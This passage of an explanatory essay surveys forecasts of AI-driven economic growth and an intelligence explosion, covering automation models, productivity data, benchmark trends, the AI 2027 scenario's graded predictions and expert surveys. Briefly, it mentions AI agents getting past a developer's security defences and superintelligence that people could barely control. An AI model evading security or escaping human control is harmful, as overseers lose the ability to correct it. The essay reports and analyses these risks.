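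The kitchen firm needs design and fitting in fixed proportions, but real firms can vary the mix. With unlimited free design, for example, they could plan kitchens that are quicker to fit. As with chips and researchers, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and it is zero when the proportions are fixed. The table shows how many times larger output would become if part of the work were free.

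| Share of work that becomes free | Workers stay put, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, fixed proportions | Workers move, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 7 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

"Workers move" means that everyone whose work AI takes over switches to the remaining tasks and does them as well as the people already there. This assumption explains much of the disagreement about partial automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that unlimited productivity in a third of the economy, or roughly half of the work people are now paid to do, would raise GDP by only 18%. They use a σ of 0.3 and leave everyone else's work unchanged. If the displaced workers all moved successfully, the gain would be nearly 80%. The actual gain would probably be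 in between, since an accountant can retrain as an electrician, but retraining takes time.

Erdil and Besiroglu get a much larger gain, a hundredfold, by assuming that AI automates 90% of tasks, that σ is 0.5 and that workers can move between tasks. They acknowledge that this treats AI labour as unlimited. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware could have run at most 100 million artificial workers in 2023.

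AI has advanced furthest in programming, but software makes up only about 2% of American GDP. On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by less than 1%. A larger effect would have to come from new uses of software or from AI research itself.

### How long do the last tasks hold out?

One of the lowest estimates comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that companies would find it worthwhile to automate a little under 5% of tasks within ten years, with an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. Even that, roughly ten times Acemoglu's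 figure, would be far from explosive growth.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which more computing power produces more capable AI, which takes over more tasks, and the extra output can pay for still more computing power. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly. Users choose their own assumptions, so it produces a range of scenarios, including explosive growth, rather than a single forecast.

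Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on history. They estimate that if Americans had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Their two simulations continue this process at different speeds.

| | What AI can do | Effect on growth |
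|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 5% of tasks within ten years | Less than 0.1 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | More tasks each year, as machines improve at their usual rate | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | The same, but all machines improve as fast as computers have | Nearly 10% a year by 2040, then an explosion before 2060 |
| *GATE* | More tasks as computing power grows | Explosive in some scenarios |

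These results differ because they make different assumptions about how long some essential tasks will still need people. Even at the computer pace, Jones and Tonetti get an explosion only once machines can do every task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says growth will not accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider dispute to the same assumption. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones expects.

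The historical data cannot settle this. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what they measured, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend. If the economy began to behave that way only now, the explosion would come several years later.

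On the other hand, AI may improve faster than the comparison with computers suggests. In the fast simulation, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability has fallen by at least a factor of three each year. But that fall is for tasks AI can already do, and the timing of an explosion depends on when it learns new ones.

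### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2017). He reasoned that better computing can make growth explode only if information can readily replace other inputs in production, which means a σ above 1. Otherwise labour and materials limit growth, and better computers eventually make no difference.

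Nordhaus proposed six tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates some of them every month in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which dropped three, mostly because they are hard to measure. The right-hand column below shows the lab's results for July 2026.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped |
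| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over 100 years away | Strong for software and research, mild for equipment |
| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped |

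In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year once owners of capital receive about 80% of all income. He found their share rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. At Nordhaus's rate, the remaining 47.3% would still take about 70 years to reach 80%.

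The Stanford researchers track twelve indicators and find strong evidence of transformation in two, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six. They conclude that there is "no decisive evidence" so far. They count an indicator as mild evidence if it is above 80% of the values they would expect from its history up to 2019, and as strong evidence if it is above 95%. Six mild or strong results are more than the two or three expected by chance, but the indicators often move together, so several could be high at once by chance. Both strong results come from shares that were rising long before today's AI. Output and productivity, which matter most, are neutral.

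These tests are better at showing that an explosion has started than at ruling one out. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, with a σ of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth looks fairly ordinary for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years. An economist running his tests halfway through that period would have found little sign of the coming explosion.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

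American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). At that rate, the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months, while explosive growth would be 6.8% over the same period. The average annual rate since 1947 is 3.1% (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Single quarters also vary a lot, and the rate was only 0.2% at the end of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

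AI did contribute to the demand. In the government's first estimate for the quarter, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But the United States imports much of this equipment, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out. Chip purchases also show only that companies expect AI to be useful, not that it has already made anyone more productive.

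Productivity is the more direct measure. Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but by only 2.4% over the full year. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They find that adoption is growing fast, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The clearest gains are in the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to FRED Blog's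 *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). If the weak-links argument is right, we would expect rapid improvement in one sector to have little effect on the total, but we would see the same pattern early in a wider change.

The total is small partly because people use generative AI for little of their working time. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that people used it in 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Even if they got twice as much done in those hours, output would rise by only about 6%. There are large differences between users, however. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has found a small group of "power users" whose agents finish in hours what used to take weeks. Brynjolfsson wrote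 in the Financial Times that AI was moving from experiment to practical use.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

AI's abilities have changed much faster than the economic statistics. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

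This is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months on complete paid projects, and it makes Acemoglu's figure of under 5% of tasks look too low for work done on a computer. A 41% success rate doesn't mean that AI can replace 41% of freelancers, since a client doesn't know in advance which projects the agent will get right. If checking an agent's work takes a tenth as long as doing the project, and a person redoes every failure, each project needs about 69% of the original human time, so the same people could complete about 1.5 times as many. Most of the benefit would come from the last improvements in reliability, because at a 95% success rate, with the same checking, they could complete nearly seven times as many.

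Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, such as managing a hospital, because they come with written instructions and the necessary files, and they end when the client accepts the work.

### Does adoption have to take decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transformation. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting those products adopted. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and that the largest economic effects will therefore take decades, however fast the methods improve.

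Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. They expect companies to need a similar reorganisation to benefit from AI. They also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

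One reply is that companies may need to reorganise less for AI agents than they did for electric motors. The freelance projects support Binder's comparison of AI with a newly arrived skilled worker, because the client sends the AI the same instructions as a human freelancer and receives the same kind of file. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. This reply is strong for work that companies already buy from outsiders, but weaker for work that depends on knowing a particular organisation or that the law reserves for people.

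The need to supervise AI could limit the gains even after everyone has adopted it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of all tasks because they cannot trust AI with them. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is a third, output could grow at most eightfold, which would take about eight years at 30% annual growth. They think a limit this tight is unlikely, but they accept that it could prevent explosive growth.

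They also point out that growth can accelerate even when adoption is steady. Suppose that firms automate 1% of today's tasks every year, that production requires tasks in fixed proportions, and that workers move to the tasks that remain. Each year's automation then removes a larger share of the remaining work. Output grows by 1% in the first year, by 2% a year after 50 years, when half the tasks are left, and by 11% when a tenth are left. When the share left falls from 4% to 3%, output grows by 33%. Modest growth in 2026 is therefore compatible both with Narayanan and Kapoor's view and with a later explosion.

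The pace of adoption mainly affects whether the developers' dates are right. A hundredfold gain in output would mean average growth of at least 30% a year only if it arrived within about 18 years. If it took 40 years, as the adoption of electricity did, average growth would be 12% a year. The forecast of a transformation within years would then be wrong, but the world economy would still grow faster on average than China's did during its long boom.

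## How good have the forecasts been, and what do outsiders expect?

Forecasters have usually expected the singularity too soon, but they have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The missed dates are a reason to doubt today's predictions, though the test results suggest those predictions may be too cautious.

### Sixty years of dates

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. The table compares this and later forecasts with what had happened by December 2026.

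| Forecast | Result | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Missed | Clear |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open | No agreed test |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029 | Open | Judges will decide a bet on it |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity in 2045 | Open | No agreed test |
| Musk, 2020: AI vastly smarter than people within five years | Missed | Depends on what "smarter" means |
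| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than the smartest person within two years | Missed, on a broad definition | Depends on what "smarter" means |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months and essentially all within twelve | Missed for the industry, closer at Anthropic | Companies count their own code |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI defined the goal and judged the result |

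Only one forecast in the table has come true, and the forecaster did the scoring. Several of the others are hard to score. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Across the software industry, people were still writing far more than a tenth of the code in September 2025, but by 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's. Musk's 2024 forecast failed if "smarter" means better at nearly everything, because the best model still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in November 2026. Someone who counted only mathematics could argue that he was about right.

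Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 will be easier to settle, because he has a formal bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass a strict Turing test by then. In the test, judges question people and a machine by text and try to tell them apart.

One missed forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster who, like Good, gave odds only slightly better than even. But Good and Musk both expected AI too soon. People who predict an early singularity get more attention than people who predict a late one, so a list of famous forecasts will make the field look more overconfident than it was.

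Many of the boldest recent forecasts are not due yet. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay that predicted AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades that prediction as open and his prediction of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as pending. His rough figure for AI revenue, about $100 billion a year, was too optimistic. The most generous estimate from March 2026 was $60 billion.

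### How "AI 2027" has held up

A detailed scenario gives outsiders much more to check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the group considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published, but their median estimates were later. The dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The medians were later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but only a couple of years before it.

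The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts twice, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in August 2026. The table gives some of the results.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading developer's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
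| First $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 | Four months late |
| Agents impressive in theory but unreliable in practice | Much as described | On pace |
| Leading developer 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 2 months at most | Wrong |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months | Right |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it | Wrong |
| Leading developer secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Probably not, since AI agents can get past the defences | Behind |

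The SWE-bench miss was larger than it looks because the best score was already about 72% when the scenario came out. Models gained only 2.5 of the 13 percentage points that Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected. By August, they thought their biggest error was their forecast of how prominent AI would become in public opinion, though they also thought they had chosen a poor survey question to measure it.

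In February, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the explosion lasts from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would last from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Part of that rise may come from a change in scoring. In August the authors left out the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, because they were old. The February score also depends on the choice of average, and would have been 75% rather than 65% if they had averaged the individual forecasts. But they do not seem to have scored themselves generously on purpose. They published their misses and admitted an error in one of their original graphs. When they concluded that AI had been speeding up research less in early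 2025 than they had thought, they counted that against themselves.

The AI 2027 forecasters' predicted dates have changed more than the grades for their predictions. FutureSearch, whose forecasters adapted the scenario's models in 2025 and expected slower progress, notes that three of the AI 2027 forecasters moved towards its view that year and two of them moved back in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. It defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

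METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasters' minds again. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Such AI would be good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

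They calculate that AI's effect on the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the scenario. METR's central estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast if better methods provide two-thirds of that progress. So Anthropic seems to be slightly ahead. But METR would not have been surprised if progress had become only 1.3 times as fast in total, in which case AI's effect would be well behind the scenario.

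In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks whether people should react so strongly to the exact points on one graph, since the laboratories had already said they were accelerating. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

Since August the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them easier to interpret but harder to score. If developers or governments slow progress and the superhuman researcher arrives in 2030, the date alone won't show whether the forecast was right.

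### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasters with no stake in an AI company have mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict many measures of technology and risk. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI later achieved.

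| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong, so these failures are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

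Knowing about these mistakes has not prevented new ones. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their median forecast was 33% by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it looked, because the score came from solving 5 of 15 problems and earlier models had together already solved 3.

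The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon also looks too low. The experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If this horizon doubles every three and a half to seven months, as METR's 50% horizon has, AI will reach eight hours less than a year after Mythos Preview.

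In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, less than a year after the panel's paper came out. If the 60% chance were spread evenly over fifteen years, the chance for the first year would be only 4%.

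People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts by 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and underestimated progress in cybersecurity and computer use. They were furthest off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

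### Why accuracy on benchmarks is not enough

People who predict benchmark scores well don't tend to agree about the singularity, so we can't follow their lead. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

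The feedback equation helps to explain why. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year but disagree about how fast research effort has grown, so one estimates the returns to research (r) at about 1.6 and the other at about 0.8. While people still do most of the research, and its inputs keep growing as before, both will forecast the same scores for next year. Once AI does all the research, the first expects runaway progress and the second expects a slowdown. Years of accurate benchmark forecasts before that point could not show which of them is right.

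Predicting benchmark results accurately may also require little insight. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. That program would not help predict a singularity, which is by definition a break in the trend. A forecaster who is good at extending trends might even be worse than average at predicting when they will break.

Benchmarks also test a narrower kind of work than real AI research. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, gives clear feedback and rarely requires an agent to handle several things at once, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code. Forecasters predicted the best RE-Bench score almost exactly (1.1 compared with an actual 1.13, where 1 is the level of a human expert), but AI with that score still could not replace researchers.

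No forecast about what follows a singularity can be tested yet, so nobody has a track record on that question. The best substitute is forecasters' record on earlier steps, such as how much AI speeds up research, but that evidence goes back only about two years.

### What surveys of researchers find

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, before most of the surprises. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

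Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers.

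The 2022 survey asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. That is surprisingly high for a profession with a reputation for scepticism, but the argument is conditional on AI doing nearly all research, so someone could accept it without expecting that to happen until 2080.

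The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel more recently, in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much. Hassabis, by contrast, now expects AGI in two to three years.

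However, these experts do not expect AI to be an ordinary technology. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 its impact would be comparable to that of agriculture, and a further 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. They made both estimates before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic.

One result shows how easily survey figures can mislead. The panel's first paper gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism on a forum, which *Introducing LEAP* records. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. If every expert were certain that 23% would say so, the survey would still give 23%, even though the experts saw no chance of a majority saying so.

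Researchers' views on policy have hardened more clearly than their forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This does not mean most of them expect an explosion, since a small chance of catastrophe can be reason enough to slow down.

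### What researchers mean by an explosion

General surveys rarely separate the automation of research from what would follow it. A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did, by asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but the question is a good one because it isolates acceleration from how soon AI will be able to do the work. The doubling METR later found at Anthropic is below the study's threshold, and AI has not yet matched the best researchers.

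For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen expressed some doubt that growth would be explosive, most often because computing power might run short.

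The clearest divide was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. To explain the difference, people in the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said that their own field rewards criticism and that companies have investors to impress. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

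Both sides agreed on what the difficulty is. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real obstacle was telling good ideas from bad ones. Agents also did worst at this when Kirgis and colleagues gave them six days to write a conference paper.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to an interview. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers on self-improvement, so people who considered the subject silly were probably less likely to take part. They also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining "exponential growth", so someone who expects steady exponential growth but no singularity could call an explosion likely.

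### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought researchers, forecasters and policy experts together in July 2025 to discuss automated AI research. In the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that participants often talked past one another because they had different models of automation in mind.

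Two of these models are familiar from the debate about feedback. In one, AI takes over more tasks and each gain speeds up the next, until progress either explodes or stalls because improvements get too hard to find. In the other, a few tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law describes. Workshop participants also discussed an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. AI research might then become very fast without ever being fully automated. A company could look for this by checking whether its researchers' jobs keep changing or shrink.

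Believers in each model can explain away results that seem to contradict it. At the time, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that developers would soon fix. Those who expected fast progress seem to have been right about this, since the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025.

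But a sceptic can reply that developers automate the easiest tasks first, so fast progress only brings them to the hard ones sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, and that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. METR's report on Anthropic supports their conclusion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues brought their predicted dates forward because of the report, but the speed-up it measured covers only well-specified tasks, where a sceptic would expect it.

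The evidence is still useful. Workshop participants agreed that explosive scenarios were possible and worth preparing for, and they wanted companies to share more data. A view that can be adjusted to fit any result should also lose credibility each time its supporters need a new excuse. The sceptics have needed several since 2022, mostly for their predictions about what AI would be able to do. People who predicted early dates have also needed excuses, mostly for their timing.

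### The disagreement in late 2026

In November 2026, Patel interviewed three people with very different expectations, none of them a complete outsider. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote some of the main studies of returns to research and explosive growth, works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking for himself.

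In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

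| Who | What they expect | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, with no slowdown | November 2027 | About 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, with no slowdown | End of 2027 | Over 50% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an explosion | End of 2028 | Over 50% |
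| Erdil | The same | End of 2028 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | General agreement that AGI exists | 2050 | About 40% |

Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are closer than they appear. A one-in-three chance each year amounts to about 57% by the end of 2028. Erdil's 20% over the same period is about 10% a year.

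Erdil says he disagrees with both of them mainly about the software-only singularity, an explosion in AI progress that needs no more chips and hardly any more real-world data. The feedback loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement and bring something like ten years of progress in six months. He does not think the evidence is strong enough to consider this likely within three years.

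Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and that this will fairly quickly eliminate today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn something.

Two people with the same evidence could disagree only slightly about each step and end up about as far apart as Kokotajlo and Erdil. As an invented example, someone who gave each of the three steps an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones had happened, would put the whole sequence at 51%, while someone who gave each 60% would put it at 22%. Patel expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed on. Both think the chance is high enough that the world needs a plan.

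The middle step has the least evidence. Some published estimates of the returns to research imply runaway progress and others imply a slowdown, and estimates of how well extra thinking can replace extra chips are similarly divided. Naam, who is known for foreseeing the fall in the price of solar power, doubts this step too, so a good record of forecasting other technologies does not settle the question.

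Their predictions for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. But if 2027 ends without superintelligence, that won't settle the disagreement. Someone who initially gave equal weight to Christiano's one-in-three chance and a 10% chance like Erdil's should then favour Erdil's view by only about 57% to 43%.
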